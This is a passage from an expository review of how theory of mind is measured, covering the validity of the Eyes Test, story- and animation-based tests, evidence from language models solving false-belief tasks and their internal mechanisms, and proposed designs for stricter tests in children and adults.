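The test's scores correlate with emotion perception and vocabulary about as closely as with other mentalising tests, so the test is not clearly separate from either. The meta-analysts concluded that it measures emotion perception rather than theory of mind, but that seems too strong for a difference between 0.33 and 0.29.

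The link with vocabulary makes sense, because a participant who does not know what "despondent" means cannot match it to a face. In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) made a shorter version with better internal consistency, and it was strongly related to vocabulary. Hafner and colleagues found that students did better if they were already familiar with the words. Montgomery and colleagues gave their students definitions of all the words, but scores still correlated with vocabulary at 0.25. The same scores correlated with Strange Stories, the triangles and the higher-order false-belief test at 0.11 or less.

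### A dispute over 1,461 studies

Wendy Higgins and three colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,461 studies that used the Eyes Test. They looked for six kinds of validity evidence, including internal consistency and agreement with other tests, and found that 63% of the studies reported none. According to the summary in Mayn and Demberg's *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026), alpha, a measure of internal consistency, ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across 132 studies, and 57.9% of the estimates were below 0.70. An alpha of 0.17 would mean that the differences between people's scores were mostly noise.

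Brett Murphy and Judith Hall defended the test in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray* (2024). They objected that readers may mistake poor reporting by a test's users for poor validity in the test itself. They also thought Higgins and her colleagues had relied too much on the internal structure of the scores and too little on how the scores relate to other things. Higgins and her colleagues kept to their conclusion in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2025).

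Murphy and Hall are right about the 63%, which shows only that researchers rarely check. The figures for alpha come from studies that did check, but their range makes the test look worse than it usually is. Yeung and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.68 across 37 reports, and *Sty in the Mind's Eye* gives 0.73. Of the four studies in Yeung's review that tested people twice, three found good agreement and one found moderate agreement. Mayn and Demberg call the evidence mixed but generally acceptable, and went on to use the test.

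The assumption that the test's 36 photographs all measure one ability is harder to defend. If they did, a statistical model with a single underlying factor should fit the answers well. Higgins and Savalei's team examined nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. On one standard measure of fit, where a model should score above 0.95, the single-factor model scored between 0.46 and 0.86. Splitting the items into positive, negative and neutral expressions helped only slightly. Alpha was below 0.70 in three of the nine datasets. The total score therefore combines items that have little in common, which makes it hard to say what a higher total means.

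### Scoring stories, films and triangles

In other tests, people explain behaviour in their own words. For *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic* (2025), Devine, Byrne and Kovatchev gave three such tests to 1,020 British children aged 8 to 13.

For the Strange Stories, a researcher read aloud five short stories about deception, misunderstanding and double bluff. In the Silent Film Task, the children watched clips of similar events and answered one question about each. Raters gave each of the children's explanations in both tests up to two points.

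In the triangles test, children described three animations in which one triangle was meant to be sneaking up on another, pretending to it or tricking it. Raters gave up to five points for intentionality (how far the child described the triangles as having minds) and up to two for appropriateness (how well the description fitted the scene). A child who describes an elaborate plot that has little to do with the film can therefore outscore one who describes the scene briefly and correctly. Yeung and colleagues distinguish accuracy from the tendency to talk about mental states, and the intentionality score seems to depend a good deal on that tendency.

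Raters mostly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was at least 0.85 for the stories, 0.87 for the films and 0.82 for intentionality in the triangles task, but only about 0.75 for appropriateness in that task. Raters can therefore apply the instructions consistently, but they might all be rewarding children who express themselves well.

These tests have a firmer basis than the Eyes Test for calling an answer correct, because writers or animators decided in advance what each character was trying to do. Silent films also remove the need to read or listen to a story, though children still have to put their explanations into words.

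### Evidence in the tests' favour

The best evidence comes from middle childhood. Devine and colleagues cite earlier work in which children's scores on these three tests were highly stable when researchers tested whole classes twice. They also cite a study in which children's scores on standard false-belief tasks at the start of primary school predicted their scores on each of the three tests at the end. Puppet shows and silent films have little in common on the surface, so a link that lasts for years suggests that the tests measure something stable. That could be mentalising, but children with good language at five also tend to have good language at ten, so researchers have to rule out language before attributing the link to mentalising.

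Devine and colleagues controlled for vocabulary, emotion recognition and executive function. They combined teachers' and classmates' ratings to measure how well each child got on at school. Children whose teachers reported more mental health and neurodevelopmental symptoms tended to have more social difficulties, and differences in mentalising scores statistically explained part of this link. The indirect effect was small (0.07 in standardised units), and because the researchers measured everything at about the same time, they could not tell what caused what. Still, if the scores reflected only vocabulary or emotion recognition, they should have explained none of the link after these controls.

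There is much less evidence of this kind for adults. Yeung and colleagues found only nine studies that tested whether scores on the eight most popular tests were related to people's social functioning or relationships, and only four gave clear support.

Mayn and Demberg's own experiment provides some indirect support. Participants saw three coloured shapes and a message from a supposed earlier player, and had to work out which shape that player meant. Suppose the message is "red", and there is a red square and a red triangle. The sender could have sent "triangle" but could not have sent "square", so "red" probably refers to the square. The researchers combined each person's scores on the Eyes Test and on questions about a Hemingway story. Among 167 people, those with higher combined scores solved more of these puzzles, even after the researchers allowed for logical reasoning and working memory.

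The messages were pictures of colours and shapes, so a large vocabulary should not have helped much. But the researchers didn't measure vocabulary, and people who take more care over online tasks may do better at all of them.

### Weak agreement among tests

Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave adults a varied set of mentalising tests, including the Eyes Test and questions about false beliefs. Montgomery and colleagues report that the correlations between tests ranged from −0.115 to 0.125, so someone's score on one test barely predicted their score on another. Navarro (2022) reports in *What is theory of mind?* that a factor analysis of the adults' scores found no clear structure, and that scores on the tests given to children correlated weakly or not at all. Montgomery and colleagues object that Warnell and Redcay chose tests for their variety rather than to check any particular theory.

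Navarro compared mentalising tests with measures of crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Some earlier work had suggested that mentalising tests might just measure general cognitive ability. Navarro concluded that they also measure something else, but that it is not a single mentalising ability.

Yeung and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of adults, which used 75 different tests between them. Of the 93 correlations between tests that they had figures for, 63 were at least 0.19. This is stronger agreement than Warnell and Redcay's results would suggest, but Yeung and colleagues used the highest correlation whenever a study reported several for the same pair of tests. Correlations for the same pair also varied a lot between studies, from 0.14 to 0.42 for the Eyes Test and Strange Stories.

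### Bad tests or several abilities

Scores on different theory-of-mind tests may correlate weakly even if mentalising is a single ability, because the scores contain too much error or depend too much on reading and vocabulary. If mentalising is several abilities, even good tests could correlate weakly, because someone may be quick to read a face but slow to work out who knows what in a complicated story.

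Many of the tests are poor. Only 35% of the 75 were designed to measure differences between individual adults, and the studies reviewed gave no reliability information for 40%. About half of the tests with usable scores were too easy on at least one part, which Yeung and colleagues defined as an average score above 85% of the maximum. Adults averaged 87% on Strange Stories and 91% on combined first- and second-order false-belief tasks, compared with 72% on the Eyes Test. When nearly everyone does well, the few errors may come from a lapse of attention or a misread sentence, and they are unlikely to match the errors on another test.

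Unreliability alone does not seem to explain the disagreement between tests. Among the eight most popular tests, 18 of 27 correlations were at least 0.19, and correcting for unreliability only raised the number to 21. The remaining disagreement could mean that the tests measure different abilities, but it could also arise because some tests are too easy, which the correction does not account for.

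What a test measures may also depend on age. Yeung and colleagues cite studies in which a single underlying ability accounted for children's and adolescents' scores on different mentalising tests. Children of the same age may differ in how well they understand minds, whereas most adults understand enough to answer the questions. A test could therefore measure mentalising reasonably well at nine but mostly measure reading or attention at 30.

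Two tests can also correlate for reasons other than mentalising. In Montgomery's study, the strongest correlation was between Strange Stories and the higher-order false-belief test, and it fell only from 0.27 to 0.26 after controlling for vocabulary, executive function and social background. But both tests involve reading a story and answering questions about it, so the correlation may partly reflect skill at following stories, which controlling for vocabulary may not remove. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that future research examine the role of narrative.

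To find out whether the tests are bad or mentalising is several abilities, researchers would have to give the same people more than one test of each supposed ability, in different formats. For example, they could test reasoning about beliefs with a written story, a silent film and a game, and emotion reading with photographs, voices and films. If these are two abilities, scores on the belief tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on the emotion tests, whatever the format. If scores correlate mainly between tests in the same format, they depend more on the format than on either ability. Yeung and colleagues add that the separate abilities should still correlate to some extent, because otherwise there would be little reason to call them all parts of mentalising.

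## Language models that pass the tests

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. If it receives the Sally-Anne story followed by "Sally will look for her marble in the", it gives a probability to every possible next word, including "basket" and "box". Models now pass many of the written tests that psychologists give to people, so they are useful for examining the tests. A model's correct answer shows that the wording of the story, together with what can be learned from other texts, is enough to produce that answer. Researchers can also study a model's processing far more closely than a child's, because they can record every step, change one, and run the same story again.

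### Altered stories

Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, solved 75% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to false-belief stories could make earlier models fail. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, models still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false belief, indirect requests and misdirection. Hu, Sosa and Ullman report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) that Strachan's team also found that people do worse on altered stories, though models did worse still.

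*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested newer models on fresh stories based on Ullman's changes, two for each of seven kinds. The models were GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They averaged 91% of the available marks on five kinds of change, but only 6% on the other two, which involved see-through containers and objects placed on top of things instead of inside them. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see where it is when he comes back. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that he would look on the chest.

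That phrase suggests the model matched the story to a familiar plot and supplied the usual ending. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports them, reporting that many errors on Ullman's stories disappear when the text spells out the physical implications. But spelling them out also makes the story less like the familiar one, so both explanations remain possible.

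All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes leading models' performance as brittle under simple changes to a test's format. Models also differ widely. On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points below them.

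### What the wording gives away

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured how well word statistics predict people's answers. They gave 192 short passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or away. The passage stops just before naming a location, as in "John thinks the book is in the". They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations, then compared the results with answers from 613 people.

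Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the first character had seen the move. The best model was right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. The best model's probabilities accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers. Much of the other 74% may be chance, since each person gave one answer and there were only about three people per passage. A firmer result is that, for every model, whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for the model's probabilities. Word statistics, as these models capture them, therefore do not fully explain why people answer differently when the character has missed the move.

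Patterns of word use seem able to explain a smaller effect, that of the verb. Both people and models named the book's original location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and the effect in people was about as large as the average effect across the models. Writers often use "thinks" when someone is wrong, so a reader can learn from ordinary usage to expect a mistake. Turkish and Chinese verbs meaning "falsely think" give preschoolers a stronger version of this hint.

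The best model came from the OLMo 2 family. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's training data do not contain these scenarios, so it cannot have memorised them. But Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, and 74.5% is not the limit for a system that learns from text. All the models that de Haan and colleagues tested got full marks on the basic Sally-Anne stories, though those stories are much more familiar.

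Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed OLMo 2 models through their training. At the end of the main training stage, the 13-billion-parameter version did better than chance on false-belief passages with "thinks" but worse than chance on those with "looks for". Later training improved its answers on the "looks for" passages. When the researchers asked about the character who had moved the object, and so always knew where it was, the model's answers still depended partly on what the other character had seen. Children who heard about the cat and the cow, by contrast, gave different, correct answers for the two animals.

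### A food truck, a photograph and a list

Correct answers do not reveal what happens inside a model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, investigated this mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers looked for the heads that respond when a belief no longer matches the world.

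Their method, causal mediation, uses pairs of stories. These two have the same correct answer:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice would look on Elm Avenue.
- Alice sees the truck on Juniper Lane, watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue and drives away. Alice would look on Elm Avenue.

Alice's belief is out of date only in the first story. The researchers run the model on both, copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If that head carries the information that the belief is out of date, the answer to the second story should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be. They measure the shift as follows, where J and E are the scores that the model gives to "Juniper Lane" and "Elm Avenue":

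effect of the head = (J − E after copying) − (J − E before copying)

Attention heads with a large effect clustered in layers 29 to 35. The researchers then used pairs of stories that had different correct answers but did not differ in whether Alice's belief was out of date. This identified heads that retrieve the answer, mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the stories differed in both respects, the heads' effects correlated almost perfectly with the sum of the two earlier sets of effects (r = 0.98).

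Sahin and colleagues repeated the procedure with two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, someone photographs the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the model has to identify the truck's location in the photograph. In the other, the model is given a few lines of Python code and has to predict what list b contains after list a changes. The command "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a, so b keeps its old contents. With "b = a", both names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

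Largely the same heads were responsible in all three tasks. Across the 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code. The researchers also extracted the signal that separates out-of-date from up-to-date cases in one task and added it to 22 of these heads during a second task. The table gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of the second task's own signal.

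| Source of the signal | Effect on belief answers | Effect on photograph answers | Effect on code answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal from photographs changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than a signal from stories about Alice did. The weaker results elsewhere in the table suggest that the three tasks share many, but not all, of the same mechanisms.

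The signal appears to work partly by directing the later heads to the old location or the current one. When the researchers removed it from false-belief stories, those heads attended more to the current location. The model still gave the correct false-belief answer 94% of the time, down from 97%, so redirecting these heads rarely changed the answer.

### Is anything specific to belief?

Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a domain-general mechanism for detecting divergence, but say it may also have circuits specific to belief. They used only three story templates, each with two possible answers. A second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, showed a similar pattern for beliefs and photographs, but they did not test it on the Python task.

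"Divergence" may also be too strong a word for what the heads detect. Perner and Leekam's objection to the photograph task applies here, because an old copy of a list is no more false than an old photograph. The heads may respond to anything that keeps an earlier value after something else has changed. That is enough to answer the question about Alice, but it does not require representing anything as wrong. A story about a signpost that points to the wrong place from the start would help show whether the heads detect error or only outdated values.

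Steele, Wen and Han found similar overlap with a different method. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), they gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models stored both colours in the same way, and a separate signal at the question selected which one to report. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), compared beliefs with paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A signal the researchers found with one kind of context also controlled the model's answers about the others, and belief did not differ noticeably from the other contexts.

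*Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads" in the Pythia family of models. Disabling these heads impairs performance on belief tasks, which shows that the models depend on them for those tasks. To show that the heads are specific to belief, researchers would also have to find that disabling them doesn't impair performance on tasks like the false-photograph task.

These findings also bear on the non-merging criterion. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who used the activity of two small models to read a character's belief separately from the real state of affairs. But the Python task also requires a model to keep two values apart, and neither is anyone's belief, so separation alone is not evidence of mentalising.

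### Games and a broken window

In story tests, the model only comments on what other people do. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, instead had models and people play two games against computer opponents. In the first, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The second was rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 did about as well as people in the first game and better in the second, but it had a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory.

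Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of possible strategies to the players' choices. In the employee game, the same strategy fitted people and GPT-5 best. It involves anticipating how one's own choices will change the opponent's expectations. Simulations of this strategy reproduced people's behaviour well, but the simulated players changed their choice on 43% of rounds, whereas GPT-5 did so on 53%. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy that best fitted people differed from the one that best fitted GPT-5.

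Another result shows that a score may reveal little about a model's strategy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored much higher when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own, although its predictions were worse than chance. Better predictions therefore cannot explain the improvement. The models in this study were closed, so the researchers could not look inside them for the cause.

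*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) presents a test designed to meet both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria. In one scenario, a speaker says "Can you open the window?" and GPT-4o-mini chooses what the listener does next. The researchers varied which characters knew that the handle was broken. The model often chose wrongly, and telling it what the characters knew about each other's beliefs did not clearly help. Lombardi and Lenci infer that earlier successes may reflect statistical associations.

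Lombardi and Lenci's test may require less mentalising than they intended. In the first three of its five versions, a listener who knows about the handle should say that the window won't open, and one who doesn't know should try to open it. The right action depends on what the listener knows, whatever the speaker believes. Lombardi and Lenci report no human scores on the same questions, so some of the choices counted as the model's errors may be ones that people would make too.

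### Matching answers and matching computation

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about models partly because "having theory of mind" can mean either giving the answers that people give or reaching those answers by the same computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which a child or animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself, or that children pass by following the same instruction.

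They also warn that wrong answers can mislead. A model may fail the transparent-bag story because it does not connect transparency with seeing, which is a failure of physical reasoning. A correct answer may also come from general knowledge. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there.

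Written tests also make it easy to notice that someone's beliefs matter. In *Mind Your Theory* (2024), Wagner, Alon and colleagues distinguish this step from working out what those beliefs are. The questions in story tests usually make the first step obvious, as does an experimenter who asks a child what Sally thinks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at identifying how many layers of belief a question involved, so the remaining task is close to a logic problem.

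The results from models therefore make a correct answer weaker evidence that a participant understands belief. A system can apparently pass a standard false-belief story with the help of a general process that also handles photographs and lists. A participant who doesn't mentalise is thus more likely to answer correctly than it might have seemed, at least if that participant has learned what the model has learned. But the models that Trott and colleagues tested had seen orders of magnitude more language than most people encounter in a lifetime. Preschoolers also usually watch dolls act out the story, so they have fewer verbal cues to rely on.

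Children may reach the same answers in a different way, since a single detector of out-of-date information would not explain why older autistic children tend to do better on the photograph task than on the false-belief task.

Language models and children can also make similar mistakes for different reasons. Late in training, the OLMo 2 model that Rivière and colleagues studied suddenly got worse at true-belief passages containing "thinks", much as children's scores on true-belief tasks fall between the ages of three and five. But the model did well on true-belief passages containing "looks for", whereas many children fail when the experimenter asks where someone will look first.

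## How to build a test that only mentalising can pass

Researchers have found ways to rule out most other explanations for passing a test of mentalising, but usually only one or two at a time. Replacing the person with an arrow can rule out a shift of attention, but not the use of a rule about how people behave. Adding a third hiding place doesn't correct for uneven timing in the films. These controls are hard to combine without making the test so difficult that failing it is only weak evidence of an inability to mentalise.

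### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Rival it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the person with an object of similar size, direction and movement | Attention shifts, spatial coding and other domain-general processes | Participants may use a rule that applies only to people |
| Let participants learn only from their own experience what someone can see | Rules learned by watching other people | Participants may forget what they learned |
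| Keep timing and movement identical across conditions | Distraction, novelty, and the after-effects of an earlier response | The conditions may differ in some way nobody has noticed |
| Ask only about the participant's own view, if the claim is that mentalising is automatic | Carry-over from deliberate mentalising | Participants may ignore the other person |
| Include a true belief and a third location | Perceptual access reasoning, and choosing the only wrong answer available | A question about a true belief may sound like a trick |
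| Make the correct answer differ from the participant's own view | Reporting one's own belief | Participants may fail because they cannot set their own view aside |
| Establish the correct answer independently | Rewarding agreement with the test's creators | People may misreport what they were thinking |

Not every test needs all seven. For example, only an explicit test has to ask about the other person's view. The correct answer to a true-belief question always matches the participant's own view, so the question is useful only alongside a false-belief question, and participants must answer both correctly to pass.

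It is hard to match a control object to a person. Nielsen and colleagues found in 2015 that an avatar slowed dot-counting more than an arrow or a rectangle did, and took this as a sign of a social process. Conway and colleagues point out that the avatar was also larger than either object.

### A preschool test with two messages

A false-belief test for preschoolers could combine three hiding places with two characters who know different things:

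1. Mia and Ben put a toy rabbit in a red box and go to separate rooms.
2. Grandpa moves the rabbit to a blue box and phones both children to tell them.
3. He moves it to a green box. He phones Ben to tell him, and phones Mia to talk about supper.
4. The experimenter asks where Mia will look for the rabbit and where Ben will look.
5. The experimenter asks where the rabbit is now, where it was first, and what Grandpa told each child.

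| How the child answers | Mia will look in | Ben will look in |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what each character believes | Blue | Green |
| Names the place where the rabbit is | Green | Green |
| Uses perceptual access reasoning | Red or blue | Red or blue |
| Expects people to look where they last saw a thing | Red | Red |
| Expects people to look where they were last told a thing is | Blue | Green |

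A child who uses perceptual access reasoning will think that neither character can see the rabbit, so both will get it wrong. That child may be right about Mia by luck but will be wrong about Ben. A child who guesses at random has a one in nine chance of being right about both, or one in 81 over two such stories. Asking about each character also makes sense because Mia and Ben know different things. Researchers would have to vary the colours and which character gets the second message, in case children prefer one colour or character.

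The rule in the last row of the table gives the same answers as an understanding of belief. Researchers could make the rule less useful by varying how Mia comes to her belief. In another story she might find a trail of straw leading to the blue box. A child with only the rule about being told would then need a second rule about straw.

This is a lot for a four-year-old to remember, so the test needs an equally demanding version that doesn't involve beliefs. Grandpa could mark the rabbit's place on two maps, move both markers when he moves the rabbit to the blue box, and move only one when he moves it to the green box. The experimenter would then ask where each map shows the rabbit. A child who fails both versions may just have lost track of the moves, while one who passes only the map version has a problem more specific to belief.

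The story also has to establish what Mia would think. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, point out that even in the standard task, if Maxi knew that his mother liked to keep food in the other cupboard, he could reasonably expect her to have moved his chocolate there. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* similarly argues that the right answer about Sally may depend on what sort of person she is. If Mia thinks Grandpa is a practical joker, she may not look in the blue box, so the experimenter should say that Grandpa always tells the truth.

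### An adult test with goggles

For adults, the aim is to find out whether people work out what someone sees when nobody has asked them to. The test could go like this:

1. Participants try on red and orange goggles with mirrored lenses and find out that one pair is opaque. They never see anyone else wear either pair.
2. They do the dot perspective task, judging only their own view. The figure in the room is sometimes a person and sometimes a desk fan, and there are red or orange goggles in front of its face or its blades.
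3. Afterwards, they answer questions about what the person could see through each pair.

The experimenters should not mention the person's view before the last step. In the goggles experiments by Furlanetto and Conway, participants read before each set of trials whether the avatar would be able to see the wall, which gave them a reason to think about its view. In the telescope experiment, Conway and colleagues let participants discover the difference for themselves.

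The next table shows how much slower people would be on inconsistent trials under five accounts. The numbers are invented for illustration and assume that a shift of attention adds 30 ms, a conflict with what the person sees adds 20 ms, and disliking the opaque goggles subtracts 20 ms.

| Account | Person, transparent | Person, opaque | Fan, transparent | Fan, opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compute what the person sees | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
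| The figure shifts attention | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The figure shifts attention, but less if it has the goggles that participants found dark | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| People register which way a person faces, but not what the person sees | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The most useful figure is a difference between two differences:

(person, transparent − person, opaque) − (fan, transparent − fan, opaque)

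This is 20 ms if people compute what the person sees, whether or not attention also contributes, and zero on the other three accounts. Without the fan, a dislike of the dark goggles would look just like mentalising, because it too would reduce the slowing by 20 ms when the person wore them. Conway and colleagues used the same logic with telescopes. They would have found a telescope effect more convincing if it appeared for the avatar and not for the arrow than if they had looked only at the avatar's results.

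Participants could still pass the goggles test without mentalising, by following the rule that people do not react to things when something opaque covers their eyes. The trick telescopes address this problem, but fewer than half of the participants in that experiment showed that they fully understood the telescopes.

### How many people to test

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect, d, which is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across people. For a 90% chance of detecting an effect when each person takes part in every condition, the approximate number is:

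n ≈ ((1.96 + 1.28) / d)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 1.28 from wanting a 90% chance of passing it. Researchers need about 14 people if d is 0.89 and about 117 if d is 0.3. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small.

People are ordinarily slower on inconsistent trials, when the figure faces fewer dots than they can see. The statistics that Conway and colleagues report for their telescope experiment imply a d of about 0.87 for this slowing, so a small study can easily detect it. But the goggles test depends on how much the slowing changes, which could be a much smaller effect. With the 17 people whom Furlanetto and colleagues analysed, the study had a 90% chance of detecting a change only if its d was at least 0.79. With Conway's 57, the d had to be at least 0.43, so even the larger study could have missed a modest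 contribution from mentalising.

Adding the fan means the test needs more participants. If the results for the fan and the person are equally noisy, and the noise in the two is unrelated, subtracting one from the other doubles the number needed. An effect of d = 0.3 for the person alone would then require about 234 participants.

### Predicting no difference

Each account in the table predicts that some effect will be absent, but a significance test cannot confirm that an effect is absent. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

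Researchers can address this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is too small to matter. Suppose they decide in advance that a change of less than 10 ms would be negligible. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10 ms. If the average change is 3 ms and its standard error is 9 ms, the interval runs from about −12 to 18 ms. The change is not significant, but it could still be large enough to matter. If the standard error is 3 ms, the interval runs from about −2 to 8 ms, and the researchers can conclude that any change is negligible. If there is really no effect, they need about 121 people for a 90% chance of ruling out effects as large as a d of 0.3 in this way.

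Conway and colleagues used a Bayes factor because, unlike a significance test, it can also provide evidence that there is no effect. The result depends on how large an effect the mentalising account predicts, so researchers also have to specify that size beforehand.

Researchers should also check that participants are slower on inconsistent trials when nothing blocks the view of the person in the scene, because otherwise there is no slowing for opaque goggles to remove. In Conway's exact repeat of the Furlanetto experiment, the slowing without goggles just missed significance when participants judged their own view, so the failure of opaque goggles to reduce it is somewhat less informative.

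### A behaviour rule for every cue

A deeper objection applies to both designs, and to any other. Children can work out what Mia believes only from what they observe, such as which phone calls she received. A critic can therefore always say that the children predicted her behaviour from the phone calls without thinking about her beliefs. *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes the philosopher Robert Lurz's general recipe for such explanations, which is to take whatever observable cues a mentaliser would use to infer a mental state and suppose that the participant uses those cues alone.

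Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, made this argument about apes and noted that research on infants and children faces a similar problem. One experiment they criticised, by Hare, Call and Tomasello, had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for hidden food. The subordinate was more likely to approach the food if the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it, or if a different dominant, which had not been watching, came in to compete. The subordinate could have understood that seeing leads to knowing, but it may simply have expected a rival that had been present and facing the food to go after it. Povinelli and Vonk thought that more experiments of this kind would not help, because "control will chase control with no end in sight".

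Povinelli and Vonk proposed a version of Heyes's goggles test with buckets. A chimpanzee finds that she can see with a blue bucket over her head but not with a red one. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and chooses which to beg from. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that she represents that person as seeing her.

This is a good answer to rules learned by watching others. But a chimpanzee who kept bumping into things while wearing the red bucket might learn only that the bucket makes her clumsy, and expect it to do the same to others. To prevent this, researchers could let participants look through the buckets, goggles or telescopes without giving them a task. Participants would then have no failed actions to generalise from, only the experience of not seeing.

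Another reply relies on generalisation. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that researchers can use two of John Stuart Mill's methods. They first change whether a person can see an object while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Then they vary why the person can't see it, for instance because the person is facing away, has closed their eyes or is behind a barrier. If the animal treats all the situations in which the person can't see the object alike, it is probably responding to the person's inability to see, which those situations have in common.

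However, these situations also have something observable in common, since turning away, shutting one's eyes and standing behind a wall all interrupt the direct line of gaze. According to a review of his 2011 book in American Scientist, Lurz thinks that a subordinate chimpanzee need only expect a dominant not to go for food to which the dominant has no direct line of gaze. Halina also adopts a minimal definition of mindreading, which requires only an internal signal that reliably varies with what another creature sees. She acknowledges that this will not satisfy those who think mindreading requires an idea of representation. Generalisation is more convincing if the situations look different in every relevant respect, as when one person wears familiar dark glasses and another looks through a trick telescope.

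More broadly, Halina argues that the objection would apply to any theory about things nobody can observe, a problem philosophers call the theoretician's dilemma. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and predicts a rash could leave out the infection and say that such fevers lead to rashes. Nobody concludes from this that there is no evidence for infections. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Halina adds that an alternative explanation can weaken the evidence if it identifies an actual confound. Phillips did this for the ball-detection task by showing that the timing of the attention check affected the results. A rule invented only to match the results does not weaken the evidence as much.

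The third reply is that mentalising is simpler. Suppose someone can fail to see a thing in six ways, and this can affect what they do in five ways. Separate rules for every combination would require 30 links. With one internal variable, 11 are enough, six leading into it and five leading out. Povinelli and Vonk accept that results could in principle take this form but deny that the data on chimpanzees do. On their view, mentalising only adds a step to reasoning about behaviour. *Snipping or Editing?* describes the comparison as between an account with two intermediate variables and an account with one.

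Both sides seem partly right. In a single experiment, the extra step adds nothing to the explanation, but over many different situations it can replace a long list of rules. That simplicity doesn't establish what the internal variable represents, because "has a clear line of gaze" could connect the six causes to the five effects just as simply as "sees".

Strictly speaking, then, any experiment could be passed without mentalising. But ruling out every possible behaviour rule is an unreasonable standard, and Lurz does not think researchers need to meet it, according to the review of *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A better standard is that participants have had no chance to learn the proposed rule, and that the same rule fails when the situation changes. People who can talk can also give verbal evidence, which apes and infants cannot. A five-year-old who says that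 Mia went to the wrong box because nobody told her about the green one, and that someone should ring her, is doing more than predicting where Mia will go. The behaviour-rule objection is therefore strongest against implicit tests.

### Scoring guesses about real people

Some researchers now measure how well people mentalise instead of trying to show that they do. According to Bird (2025), in *The enduring importance of the "fine cuts" approach to psychology*, researchers usually define theory of mind as representing mental states, but their tests measure how accurately people infer them. Long, Catmur and Bird (2025), in *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, argue that most tests measure neither well. They offer the Interview Task as a better measure of accuracy, because it avoids the ground-truth problem by using real people instead of fictional characters.

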